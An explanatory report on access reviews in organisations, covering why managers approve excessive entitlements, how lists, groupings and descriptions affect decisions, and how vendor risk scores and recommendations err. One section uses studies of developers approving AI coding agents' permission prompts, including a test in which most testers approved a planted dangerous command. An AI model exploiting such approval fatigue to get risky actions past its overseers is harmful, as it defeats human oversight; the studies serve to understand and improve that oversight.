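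Managers face a similar choice in an access review. Suppose someone asks Maria's new manager whether a procurement employee who can create suppliers should also be able to approve payments. He would probably say no. But when Maria's existing right to approve payments appears on his list, he may let her keep it. The risk is the same, but now he would have to take something away from her.

Baumer and colleagues describe a related effect, in which people accept a preselected answer more readily than they decide against it. Existing access has a similar advantage in most access reviews, even when the software selects nothing, because it continues until somebody removes it. The South African bank's software was supposed to withdraw any access that a manager failed to review, but one manager said that this didn't happen in practice.

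A tired reviewer should do better after a break or with a shorter list, but status quo bias should affect the first item in a review as much as the sixtieth. The bias should weaken if the question changes, for example from "Should Maria keep this?" to "Would you grant Maria this today?"

Status quo bias also differs from fear of the consequences, since people may favour what exists even when a mistake wouldn't hurt them. The students in Baumer and colleagues' experiment leaned towards approval in a balanced test, although they had no coworkers to annoy. This is consistent with status quo bias, but the students may simply have assumed that most access is correct.

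This assumption is partly reasonable, because whoever approved Maria's payment right may have known more about it than her current manager does. But that person approved it for a job in accounts payable, so the approval is very weak evidence of what she needs in procurement. A reviewer should rely less on an approval the older it is and the more the person's work has changed since.

An organisation could measure how existing access influences its reviewers by asking a random half of them the usual question and the other half the "grant it today" version. If the second group removed more of the excessive access without removing more of the needed access, the wording of the question would be part of the problem. The tax agency's audit can't settle this, because the auditors changed the wording and also asked about only a sample of employees.

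### Do reviewers get tired?

Approval fatigue is the most popular explanation and the easiest to test, because it predicts that reviewers will be more careful at the start of a list than at the end, or in their first campaign than in their tenth.

Some of the best recent figures on how often people approve requests come from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask permission before they act, so developers face the same kind of question repeatedly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. This is close to the 98.7% of decided entitlements that reviewers kept in the European campaign, and it is just as ambiguous as evidence of rubber-stamping, since most of the commands are probably safe.

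Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which the right answer was known. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

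The drop fits the fatigue explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have included more fast clickers, who may have been careless from the start. The testers were also not protecting their own files. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly.

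Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it would explain only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, they would have caught 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%, and still approved 83%. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their everyday work, in which case a break or a shorter session would help them little.

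Yu and colleagues studied the habits that code reviewers form over months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the AI-written changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. But only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

To check whether this was just a change over time, the researchers estimated separate effects for the date and the number of reviews a person had done. Experience was linked to more approvals, while the date made little difference. That counts against the idea that the agents' code simply improved for everyone, although the two effects are hard to separate because each person's experience grows over time. Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes, so repetition evidently doesn't have to lead to approval rates of 97% or 98%.

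Developers' accounts suggest that fatigue is only one reason people approve requests without careful review. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Managers with an audit deadline are also under time pressure.

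Another cause is that the prompts may not give reviewers the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions had been approved automatically, for example because the user had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. A manager could similarly approve a role without knowing what it includes, even when well rested.

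People can also be careful with one task and careless with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Similarly, Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easier to relate to the user's goals than a single command is, and it appears less often. Plans may also be wrong more often, so the gap doesn't prove that users read them more carefully.

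Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. Developers who use agents heavily may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so the finding doesn't show that the knowledge made them careless. Still, it gives little reason to expect that managers will read their lists if someone explains the dangers to them.

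All of this evidence comes from software development. A permission prompt interrupts a developer's work, while an access review arrives as a list that a manager can postpone, divide up or approve in bulk. No published study seems to report how approval rates change with an item's position in a real access review. In 2024, Baumer and colleagues could name only four papers on access reviews of any kind.

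Such a study would be fairly easy to run. The software would put each reviewer's items in random order, because a list sorted by application or employee might have more excessive access in one part than in another. It would also record the order in which the reviewer decided the items and whether they used bulk approval. If reviewers removed 1.5% of items in the first half of their lists and 0.9% in the second, about 5,000 decisions in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. The study would need somewhat more because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be alike, but the European campaign had more than 70,000.

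A falling removal rate would support the fatigue explanation. If the rate was equally low throughout, shorter lists would probably not help much, and the organisation should consider the other causes.

### When better information would help

The causes differ in what they predict if a manager receives a clearer list with the same items on it.

| Cause | Would clearer information help? |
|---|---|
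| The manager doesn't know what the access allows or why the person has it | Yes, directly |
| The manager suspects an exception | Yes, if the list shows the reason for the access and when it should end |
| The manager is tired or has too many items | Only if it makes each decision quicker |
| A removal costs the manager more than an approval | Only if it makes checking very quick or leaves almost no doubt |
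| Existing access seems to need no justification | Probably not much |

Real campaigns contain both kinds of mistake. In the European campaign, one extra field on the list could have stopped the system administrator from approving departed employees' access. At the tax agency, more information about the accounts might not have changed the managers' decisions.

AuthzMap, a new interface Jaferian and colleagues designed to give reviewers better information, made five of seven test tasks more efficient but improved accuracy in only one. Faster checks could still matter in practice, because the manager in the cost example would skip a ten-minute check but do a one-minute check.

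An organisation can sample its approvals to find out whether managers who wrongly approved access knew enough to refuse it. For each wrongful approval, it can show the manager the same line again, with no added information, and ask whether the employee needs the access. If the manager immediately says no, they already had the knowledge, so the organisation has to change the question or the consequences of answering it. If the manager has to ask what the entitlement does, the organisation first has to make the list clearer.

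## Preparing the list so that a manager can decide

Before a manager sees any score or recommendation, the staff running the campaign choose which items to include, how to arrange and word them, and who receives them. These choices can save reviewers a lot of work, but they can also hide the items that a review should find.

### Shortening the list

The easiest items to take off the list are the accounts of people who have left. GitLab handles these separately, and they made up 54 of the 139 unneeded accounts in the tax agency's audit. Schira (2018), in *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, recommends connecting the personnel system to the access management system so that access ends automatically when someone leaves or changes jobs. Schira, who led a security compliance programme at the pizza company Domino's, argues that reviews find little after this and that organisations can hold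 them less often.

Schira gives no figures, and the method depends on the quality of the personnel records. Contractors may be missing from them, and nobody can match an account called "test2" to a person. A cleanup that also deletes unused accounts may lock out someone on parental leave. Disabling such accounts for a while before deleting them makes the mistake easy to reverse.

Automatic removal also changes what the removal rate means. Managers can easily recognise departed employees' accounts, so once these are gone, the rate will fall even if managers are as careful as before.

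Organisations can also leave out of the review any access that a rule grants automatically, such as a shared calendar for everyone in marketing. In a talk on fixing access recertification published by KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, the speaker argued that it is enough to check that the rule and the data behind it are correct, without reviewing each entitlement. The speaker guessed, from long experience, that rules could assign about 90% of all entitlements, which would cut a manager's list from 240 lines to 24. But a bad rule gives surplus access to everyone it covers, and the managers who know those people's work would no longer see that access on their lists.

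A third way to shorten the list is to leave out whatever hasn't changed. Schira suggests reviewing access when a role or entitlement changes and covering the rest at fixed intervals. Baumer and colleagues also think limiting some reviews to new or changed access could improve decisions. The manager gets a few items at a time, while the reason for each change is still easy to remember.

Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. Maria's payment right hasn't changed in a year, but her job has. Software that flags only changed entitlements would leave out the one item that matters. A transfer should therefore trigger a review of all the person's entitlements.

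Even that would miss gradual changes, like those at the tax agency, where some employees' duties had changed while they stayed in the same job. Leaving out unchanged items is also safe only if the last approval was sound. If the manager rubber-stamped it, any mistake stays hidden until the next full review. Organisations still need full reviews, and PCI DSS requires one every six months.

### Grouping what remains

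Grouping items can reduce the number of separate decisions without shortening the list. The specialists Baumer and colleagues interviewed suggested grouping items by application, by how critical the access is or by known past changes. They also suggested grouping together people who are leaving. A manager can then remove all of a person's access with one decision instead of rejecting twenty lines.

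How the software groups entitlements affects which mistakes are easy to see. If it groups the finance system's entitlements by permission, Maria appears as the only procurement employee among the accounts payable clerks who can approve payments. If it groups them by employee, her right to approve payments appears next to her right to create suppliers, so the dangerous combination is easier to notice. Grouping by employee suits a line manager, but the system's owner sees staff from every department and is better served by grouping by permission.

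Grouping can also encourage careless bulk approval. If nine people in a group of ten obviously need the access, a busy manager may approve all ten. One safeguard is to let managers approve people together only if they have the same job and the same permission, and to list everyone else separately. Two of the specialists mentioned the extra work of setting up and maintaining the groups as a drawback.

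### Choosing who decides

Managers tend to know the employees, while system owners tend to know the permissions, so often neither can decide alone. Kern (2026) explains in the doctoral dissertation *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* that the central access management team understands how the organisation's access is structured but usually can't answer detailed questions about employees' tasks or particular permissions.

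Line managers are a convenient choice of reviewer because nearly every employee has one, but some of the 11 managers interviewed at the South African bank for *User resistance to the access review component of sailpoint identityiq by managers* thought they were the wrong people to ask. One was comfortable reviewing only the groups they owned, because they knew what each group was for and who should be in it. A senior manager wanted team administrators, cost centre owners and financial managers to review access to the system they were responsible for.

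System owners have the opposite problem. For example, the administrator in the European campaign approved access for people who had left. A KuppingerCole report on access reviews recommends balancing managers' reviews by involving owners selectively. Sending every item to both would double the work, and each might rely on the other to catch mistakes.

It may be more efficient for the owner to explain once what a permission allows and which tasks require it, and for the manager then to decide whether a particular employee performs those tasks. In the European campaign, 71,464 decisions concerned 1,623 permissions, or about 44 decisions per permission. If owners spent ten minutes describing each permission, the work would take about 270 hours, or 14 seconds per decision. Most descriptions could be reused in the next campaign.

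### Describing access in plain words

In an example from the study of the South African bank, a right that people would call "Analyst Access" to a trading system might appear as `\\A-OCR-@#QQD`. The bank's software had a field for descriptions, but managers at every level complained that descriptions were missing or names were unclear. Some reviewers met their employees to find out what the access was for, which takes time and relies on the word of the person who would lose the access.

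KuppingerCole's report recommends uniform names and understandable descriptions so that managers can make informed decisions instead of rubber-stamping. A good description tells the manager what someone can do with the access, such as "can approve supplier payments of up to $10,000". "Standard finance access" is easier to read than "FIN_AP_07" but no more useful, because it leaves this information out.

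Descriptions also go out of date. Suppose a role is described as "can view invoices", and an administrator later gives it the right to approve payments. Managers will then approve the role without knowing about the new right. This can be worse than no description, because a manager who sees only a code at least knows that they don't understand it. Whoever changes a role should have to update its description at the same time.

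### The AuthzMap experiment

Jaferian and colleagues tested whether a better interface helps people review access. They designed the interface, AuthzMap, using activity theory, which studies how people use tools to reach their goals within a social setting. They based the design on their interviews about what reviewers need to know.

An exploratory study with 340 participants compared AuthzMap with two commercial review systems on seven tasks. AuthzMap made people more efficient in five tasks. It made them more accurate in one task and less accurate in another, with no reported effect on accuracy in the remaining five.

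A conference poster on the study, *Helping users review and make sense of access policies in organizations* (2014), also gives 340 participants, but the abstract of Jaferian's thesis, from later that year, gives 430. The thesis may include people who took part later or whom the paper excluded. The results are the same, except that the thesis abstract leaves out the task in which accuracy fell.

The experiment is good evidence that a different interface can save effort, but it gives little reason to think reviewers decided better. It also compared whole systems, so it can't show which features of AuthzMap helped. In a real campaign, managers might use the time they save to check more items or just finish sooner.

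### What ten specialists expected

For many other changes to the list, the only evidence is expert opinion. Baumer and colleagues asked their ten specialists how various changes would affect each of the five difficulties of access reviews, from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). The table shows the ratings for changes to the list and to the effort of deciding, along with one for the team that runs the review.

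| Change | Scale | Lack of knowledge | Frequency | Human error | Exceptional cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping and sorting items | +2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Making information easier to understand | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Showing more information | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Highlighting | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Persuasive wording | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Making decisions take more effort | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
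| Making decisions take less effort | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| A team with a good reputation | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |

These ratings are the specialists' expectations, not measured effects. The specialists all worked in Germany. They ran reviews, advised on them or built the software, so line managers might have answered differently. The researchers also adjusted the average ratings slightly after comparing the specialists' arguments, so small differences between the numbers are unimportant.

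Grouping received the best overall ratings of the changes to the list itself. The specialists expected it to help with all five difficulties, though it takes work to set up. They expected highlighting to help most with exceptional cases and not to help with lack of knowledge. A red mark may draw a manager's attention to "FIN_AP_07", but it doesn't explain what the code means.

Showing more information also crowds the screen and makes it harder to read. The software can show a few fields and hide the rest until the reviewer asks for them. But as the specialists' answers suggested, a reviewer may not realise that a hidden field matters. If the date of Maria's transfer is hidden, her manager will look for it only if they already suspect a problem.

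The ratings for effort reflect a trade-off. Having to give a reason may make a reviewer think again, but it also makes the review longer and more annoying. One specialist's organisation required a note for each entitlement, and a reviewer got around this by typing question marks in every field.

Baumer and colleagues give a narrower example, in which reviewers have to justify only the decision to keep a high-risk entitlement, so there are fewer notes to write and read. But a note may not be enough to make a manager check. In the earlier cost example, approving an entitlement unchecked costs the manager $1.25 on average. A note that takes two minutes would raise this to $3.25, still far less than the $10 cost of a check.

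The specialists rated the reputation of the team running the review as important as grouping. They thought managers would be more willing to ask questions and report mistakes if the team was approachable. One specialist had set up chat groups where reviewers could ask each other questions and see their colleagues' progress. An organisation can do this without changing its review software.

They were less confident about pressuring reviewers. They expected reminders to increase participation but also to push some people into quick, uninformed decisions. One said some colleagues filter the reminder emails automatically and never look at them again. They also expected threats, such as telling a reviewer's boss about a missed deadline, to make decisions worse.

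### Adding facts to the list

*Leveraging Dynamic Information for Identity and Access Management* (Puchta, Groll and Pernul, 2021) describes real access reviews at two companies, each with more than 5,000 employees. Each company held one review with an extra field of information and one without it. Puchta worked for Nexis, which makes the software that the companies used.

| Company | Extra information | Items reviewed | Removed |
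|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | Whether the permission was still needed | 23,260 | 21.62% |
| Finance and insurance | None | 9,006 | 4.67% |
| Engineering | Whether anyone had used the access in the past six months | 3,635 | 7.21% |
| Engineering | None | 17,212 | 2.72% |

Reviewers removed a much larger share of items when they had the extra information, and the differences are too large to be chance. In each company, most reviewers took part in both reviews, and they had the same interface, emails and support documents each time. But the two reviews covered different kinds of items, as the researchers acknowledge, and this could explain much of the difference.

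At the finance company, the review with extra information covered entitlements that didn't belong to any role the company had designed. Such access is more likely to be left over from an earlier job or project. The other review covered the roles themselves and a set of trainee accounts, where one would expect less surplus access.

The extra field at the finance company was also close to a ready-made answer. It showed, as a yes or no, whether departments had said in workshops that they still needed each permission. The managers may have considered this carefully or simply copied it, so the 21.62% doesn't show how much they would remove if they were given only facts and had to draw their own conclusions.

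The engineering company's usage data were closer to plain facts, but the decisions were also easier. Reviewers decided which smaller roles should stay inside a larger role. They saw whether any member of the larger role had used each smaller one in the past six months, but they didn't see a list of the members. In the other review, reviewers decided on the access of individual accounts. Removing something that nobody in a group has used is less likely to cause complaints than taking access away from a particular colleague.

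Puchta and colleagues treat a higher removal rate as a sign of a better review, but they didn't check whether the removals were correct. Some of the smaller roles may have been for tasks people do only once a year. A company could separate the effect of the extra field from differences between the items by showing the field for a random half of the same list. It could then check whether a sample of the decisions was correct.

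No later study seems to have done this. Kern describes research that used a large pharmaceutical technology company's records of past access changes to find 1,157 role assignments that looked unusual for the people who held them. Company experts confirmed that some were probably excessive, but checking them all would have taken too much work. The research didn't test whether this information would change reviewers' decisions. Software companies have added similar data to their products. SailPoint's *Activity data* (2024), a webinar announcement, describes showing reviewers how often people have used a source of access in the past 90 days.

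### Rewriting one entry

The experiment by Baumer and colleagues used a fictitious marketing department, in which a trainee had interned with the graphic design team and then moved to social media. Suppose his name is Jonas Weber, and the head of marketing receives this invented entry:

`jweber3 | MKT_DAM_RW_02 | created 14 September | last access 3 March`

The manager may guess that "MKT" stands for marketing, see that Jonas used the access recently and approve it. A clearer version would be:

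> Jonas Weber, a trainee, can change and delete images in the company's design archive. He received this right in September as a graphic design intern and moved to the social media team in January. Since then he has opened images but changed none. Without the right, he could still view and download images. The service desk could restore the right within a day. Does his current work require him to change or delete images?

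Each added fact has to come from somewhere, and each can be wrong:

| Added fact | Source | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| His job and current team | Personnel database | Staff may record a move late |
| His earlier team and the date he moved | Change history in the personnel database | It won't show new duties within the same job |
| What the right allows | Owner of the design archive | The description may be out of date |
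| Why he received it | Original access request | The request may be missing or give no reason |
| How he has used it since January | Activity log of the design archive | A rare but necessary task may not appear |
| What he could do without it | Owner of the design archive | The answer may depend on another right that he is also about to lose |
| How quickly he could get it back | Service desk | The real wait may be longer |

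The date of last access suggested that Jonas still needed the right, but the new entry shows that he had only opened images, which he could do without it. His manager also answers a question about his work, which is familiar, instead of one about a code. And the manager has less reason to fear removing the right by mistake, because the damage would be small and easy to repair.

The entry is 76 words long and takes about 19 seconds to read. A reviewer with 84 entries, the average in the European campaign, would need about 27 minutes just to read them. That is reasonable once a quarter, but a manager with 240 entries would need an hour and a quarter. The organisation could keep the full text for access that might do serious harm and use a single sentence for the rest.

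The manager may also know something that no database contains, for example that Jonas is about to cover for a designer who will be on leave until June. The best answer would then be to keep the right until June, but many managers would click "keep" if the software didn't let them set an end date.

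## How risk scores and recommendations are produced

The rewritten entry for Jonas gives his manager only facts, whereas recommendation software also produces a conclusion. It turns similar facts into signals, combines them into a score and suggests removing the access if the score crosses a threshold. The usual signals, each prone to its own kind of error, are how recently the person used the access, how many of their peers have it, how much damage it could do, whether it conflicts with their other access, and what earlier reviewers decided.

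### Time since last use

*Optimization of Access Control Policies*, by Kern, Baumer and colleagues, surveys methods for correcting access rights. In usage-based methods, software compares a log of what people did with the list of what they are allowed to do. A permission that someone hasn't used for a set period, such as a year, becomes a candidate for removal. The researchers consider this well suited to finding large amounts of leftover access.

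The method does not reliably separate surplus access from access that people need only occasionally, like the accountant's right to close the books each December. With a 90-day limit, that right looks unused for about nine months of the year, so three out of four quarterly reviews would flag it. A 13-month limit would avoid this mistake, but surplus access would then go unflagged for more than a year after its last use.

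The method misses surplus access that people still use. Maria's payment right looked active for weeks after her transfer because she was helping her former team, and it would have looked just as active if she had been using it to commit fraud.

Often no log shows whether someone has used a permission. Kern writes that access logs are significantly limited in availability and analytical power, and also notes the risk of workplace surveillance. An application may record that Maria signed in but not that she approved a payment. If the software treats a missing record as disuse, it will flag everyone who has the permission, so showing "unknown" would be safer.

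Change histories are a possible substitute because they record when people's jobs and access changed, not what people did. In the pharmaceutical company study that Kern describes, an algorithm searched the history for rules linking changes in people's details to changes in their roles, for example that people who join a certain department receive a certain role. The 1,157 unusual role assignments contradicted 20 such rules, each with a confidence of at least 95%, meaning that the second part of the rule held at least 95% of the time when the first part did. But the algorithm learns what usually happens, so if people usually keep their old roles after a transfer, it won't find a rule that they should lose them.

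### Rarity among peers

Software can also compare a person's access with that of similar people. A simple score is:

rarity = 1 − (number of peers who hold the entitlement ÷ number of peers)

The score is 0 if all the peers hold the entitlement and 1 if none do. Maria's new department has ten people, so she has nine peers. With invented numbers, three of her entitlements score as follows:

| Entitlement | Peers who hold it | Rarity | Does Maria need it? |
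|---|---|---|---|
| Create suppliers | 8 of 9 | 1 − 8/9 = 0.11 | Yes |
| Approve payments | 1 of 9 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 | No |
| Export all suppliers' bank details | 9 of 9 | 1 − 9/9 = 0 | No |

If the software flags everything above 0.5, it flags only the payment right. That is correct for the first two entitlements but not for the third, the export right. The whole department received that right for a data migration two years ago, and it looks normal because everyone still has it.

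The opposite mistake happens with specialists. If Maria were the only person in the department who filed customs declarations, her right to file them would score 1, even though she needs it.

The scores also depend on who counts as a peer. Software that groups people by department relies on up-to-date personnel records. If it groups them by shared access instead, it can put someone who has changed jobs with people in their old job. Suppose Maria has kept most of her old access, so the software groups her with twelve accounts payable clerks. All twelve can approve payments and none can create suppliers. Her right to approve payments, which she no longer needs, now scores 0, while her right to create suppliers, which she needs for her new job, scores 1.

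### Sensitive access and conflicting duties

A sensitivity grade measures how much harm someone could do with an entitlement. It doesn't measure whether a particular person needs that entitlement, and the people with the most sensitive access often have it for good reason. A payroll manager, for example, has to be able to change salaries.

Someone also has to assign the grades, and grading whole applications takes less work than grading each permission. But grading by application gives viewing an invoice the same grade as approving a payment. Grading permissions individually misses dangerous combinations, such as Maria's rights to create suppliers and approve payments.

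Rules about conflicting duties are meant to catch such combinations. Kern describes interviews with seven people who manage these rules at six companies. At five of the companies, most of the rules apply to classes of duties rather than individual permissions. An organisation might define a class for managing suppliers and another for paying them, assign permissions to each, and forbid anyone to hold permissions from both.

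Defining conflicts between classes of permissions makes the rules much easier to maintain. One financial company had 14 classes and 32 forbidden pairs of classes. Listing the same rules as pairs of conflicting roles would have taken 12,295 entries. But the software can find a conflict only if somebody has put both permissions in the right classes. The company had assigned classes to 274 of its 7,972 permissions and 209 of its 2,494 roles. That may be enough if the rest are harmless, but the software would miss any conflict involving an overlooked permission.

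A conflict also doesn't show which of the two entitlements to remove. Maria should lose the payment right and keep the right to create suppliers, but the rule treats both the same way.

### Earlier decisions

The software may count a reviewer's last approval of an entitlement in favour of keeping it. How much that approval should count depends on how careful the reviewer was. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entitlements are excessive, and two reviewers each decide on all 1,000 without removing any that people need.

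| | Careful reviewer | Rubber-stamping reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive entitlements removed | 160 | 10 |
| Entitlements approved | 840 | 990 |
| Share of approved entitlements that are excessive | 4.8% | 19.2% |

Before the review, an entitlement had a 20% chance of being excessive. The careful reviewer's approval lowers that chance to less than 5%, but the rubber-stamping reviewer's approval hardly changes it. Software that treats the two approvals alike gives far too much weight to the rubber-stamped one.

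Software that learns from earlier decisions can therefore learn to treat rubber-stamped approvals as correct. If it is trained on data made up mostly of approvals, like the European campaign's, it will tend to recommend keeping nearly all access. If reviewers then follow its recommendations, their decisions make the software look accurate and become training data for the next campaign. Kern and colleagues point out that how well learning-based methods work depends on their training data. They think such methods may be better at maintaining access rights that are already in good order than at repairing bad ones.

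Removals are more informative than approvals. Reviewers tend to keep access when in doubt, so Kern argues that the access they do remove was very likely excessive. However, there are very few removals to learn from.

### Likelihood and harm

Access is more or less likely to be excessive depending on how long ago it was last used, how rare it is and what was decided about it before. Its sensitivity affects how much harm misuse would cause. Likelihood and harm are commonly multiplied to give a single risk score, but reviewers can't tell from that score what they should do.

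Take two entitlements with invented costs to the organisation:

| | Edit the staff newsletter | Change employees' bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is excessive | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of a wrongful approval | $20 | $180 |
| Risk score (the two multiplied) | 18 | 18 |
| Cost of a wrongful removal | $50 | $50 |

The scores are identical, but the expected costs of the possible decisions are not:

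| | Edit the staff newsletter | Change employees' bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Approve unchecked | $18 | $18 |
| Remove unchecked | $5 | $45 |
| Check first | $10 | $10 |

The organisation should remove the newsletter right without spending time on it, but should check the right to change bank details, even though the person probably needs it. A reviewer who sees only "risk: 18" for both can't tell them apart, but could if the labels were "probably not needed, little harm" and "probably needed, serious harm".

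### What three products do

The table draws on three vendors' published descriptions of how their recommendations work: Microsoft's documentation for its Entra access management service, SailPoint's *Access Recommendations* and Okta's *Governance analyzer*.

| | Microsoft Entra | SailPoint | Okta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Last sign-in; position in the organisation chart | Access that peers have; personal attributes | Last use; past decisions; how the person got the access; changes in their job details; conflicting duties |
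| Suggests removal if | The person hasn't signed in for 30 days, or is unusually far from the rest of the group in the chart | 70% or fewer of the peer group have the access | A machine learning model favours it, or duties conflict |
| Exclusions | For the chart method, groups of more than 600 and people with no recorded manager | People without a peer group; the contents of roles; accounts not linked to a person | Anything except groups, applications, entitlements and bundles of entitlements |
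| Reviewer sees | Suggested action and last sign-in date | An icon for or against, with details on request | Recommendation, with a warning or green check for individual signals |

In reviews of group membership, Microsoft Entra's inactivity rule checks whether each person has signed in to any part of the organisation's Microsoft environment. It would never flag someone who signs in every morning, however long ago they last used the access the group gives them. In application reviews, Entra uses the person's last activity in that application, which is more relevant but still doesn't show which permissions they used. Entra also doesn't update the sign-in date after the review begins, so someone who returns from leave a day later still has a "deny" beside their name.

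The organisation chart method would probably do better with Maria. It calculates each person's average distance from the other members of a group. In Microsoft's example, a group called Fresh Skin contains Debby, Irwin and Emily from the cosmetics division and Phil from personal care. Microsoft doesn't give the distances, but suppose the three cosmetics employees are two steps from one another and six from Phil. Phil's average is then 6, and the others each average (2 + 2 + 6) ÷ 3, or about 3.3. If the difference is statistically significant, the software recommends removing Phil.

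Maria would also stand out in a group of accounts payable staff, as long as the directory shows her new manager. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations* (2023) warns that the method won't work without an accurate directory. The method also has trouble with groups that cross departments on purpose. Phil, for example, may be in Fresh Skin because the project needs someone from personal care.

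SailPoint's software forms peer groups from people who share entitlements, so it could wrongly group Maria with her former colleagues. SailPoint updates the groups regularly and also uses personal attributes, which may reduce the problem.

The 70% threshold is strict. If half a team handles imports and the other half exports, each half's specialised access falls below it. Unless the software separates the two halves, everyone gets advice against access they need. SailPoint also says that statistical methods determine the decision threshold, but doesn't explain how this fits with a fixed 70%.

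**Okta** shows the reviewer more of the reasons behind its advice, but some of its signals depend on one another. Its software warns the reviewer if a person's department or similar details have changed since the last approval. Suppose Maria transfers in January, and in March her manager approves all her access without reviewing it. In June, the software finds no change since March, so it can show one green check for her job details and another for the earlier approval, even though both depend on the same careless approval.

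Indicators based on how a person received access can also falsely reassure the reviewer. Okta gives a green check to any entitlement that came through a bundle, policy or collection. Maria's payment right came with her old role, so if that role was set up as a bundle, the right gets a green check even though she no longer belongs in the role.

Another of Okta's warnings can appear when someone last used the access longer ago than the average for all users. Unless everyone last used it on the same date, at least one person will meet this condition, even if everyone used it this week.

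When duties conflict, Okta recommends removal whatever the other signals show. If both of Maria's conflicting rights are in the campaign, Okta would seem to recommend removing both. It tells reviewers to consider the conflicts together and decide which entitlements to address, but a manager who accepts both recommendations will remove a right that Maria needs.

Other vendors leave more of this to the customer. In Ping Identity's *PingOne Advanced Identity Cloud*, administrators use sliders to set what counts as a low-, medium- or high-confidence recommendation. A recommendation labeled high confidence at one company may therefore be labeled medium at another, and neither label is a measured error rate.

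Microsoft says organisation chart recommendations make reviewers more efficient and reduce fatigue. SailPoint's *AI-driven Access Recommendations* promises "faster and better access decisions". But the technical descriptions from Microsoft, SailPoint and Okta don't report how often the recommendations are correct. SailPoint and Okta describe their advice as guidance or information and leave responsibility for the decision with the reviewer.

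### How often a flag is right

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag. Suppose it flags 70% of excessive entitlements and 10% of justified ones. Among 10,000 entitlements, the result depends on the base rate:

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive entitlements | 2,000 | 500 |
| Of these, flagged | 1,400 | 350 |
| Justified entitlements | 8,000 | 9,500 |
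| Of these, flagged | 800 | 950 |
| Total flags | 2,200 | 1,300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 27% |
| Share of unflagged entitlements that are excessive | 7.7% | 1.7% |

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of excessive entitlements that the detector flags and *f* the share of justified ones that it flags:

share of flags that are right = *p* × *t* ÷ (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

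The 20% column is close to the 22.8% average that specialists gave Baumer and colleagues. But base rates can vary widely within one organization. In the tax agency's five systems, between 4% and 49% of the sampled employees no longer needed access. If this detector worked equally well in all five, its flags would be right 23% of the time in the system with the lowest rate and 87% of the time in the one with the highest. A reviewer who had learned to trust it on the high-rate system would trust it far too much on the low-rate one.

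The table also shows when flags save work. At the prices in the earlier cost example, a ten-minute check is worthwhile if the chance of excess is between 5% and 95%. All the flagged items fall within that range at both base rates. At a base rate of 20%, the unflagged items do too, so the organisation should still check the whole list. At a base rate of 5%, even though most flags are wrong, it can skip the unflagged items and check 1,300 entitlements instead of 10,000.

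Flags also become less accurate when campaigns repeat. Suppose reviewers at the company with the 20% base rate check every flag, remove the 1,400 flagged entitlements that are excessive and keep the 800 that are justified. If nothing else changes before the next campaign, the same detector will flag only those 800 again. Every flag will be wrong, and the detector will still miss the 600 excessive entitlements that remain. The software could suppress flags that a reviewer has already rejected, but that would also hide any excessive entitlements the reviewer kept without checking.

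### Predicting Amazon's decisions

To estimate a detector's real accuracy, researchers need entitlements already known to be appropriate or inappropriate, and these are scarce. In *Machine Learning in Access Control*, Nobi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) list the lack of public real-world datasets among the field's open problems. Many researchers have therefore used data that Amazon released for a prediction competition.

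OpenML's *amazon_employee_access* (2022) describes its records as dating from 2010 and 2011, when people at Amazon manually allowed or denied employees access to resources. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) describes each record as an employee's request, with the employee's attributes, a number identifying the resource, and the decision. Of about 32,800 requests, 1,897 (about 6%) were denied.

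Models can predict these decisions moderately well. FastML's *Amazon aspires to automate access control*, a blog post written during the competition, reports that an AUC of 0.875 would then have placed an entrant comfortably in the top fifth. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen approved request above a randomly chosen denied one, so guessing would score 0.5. Under a common statistical assumption, the hypothetical detector in the previous example would score about 0.90. If it flagged 70% of the denied requests and 10% of the approved ones, only about three in ten of its flags would be correct.

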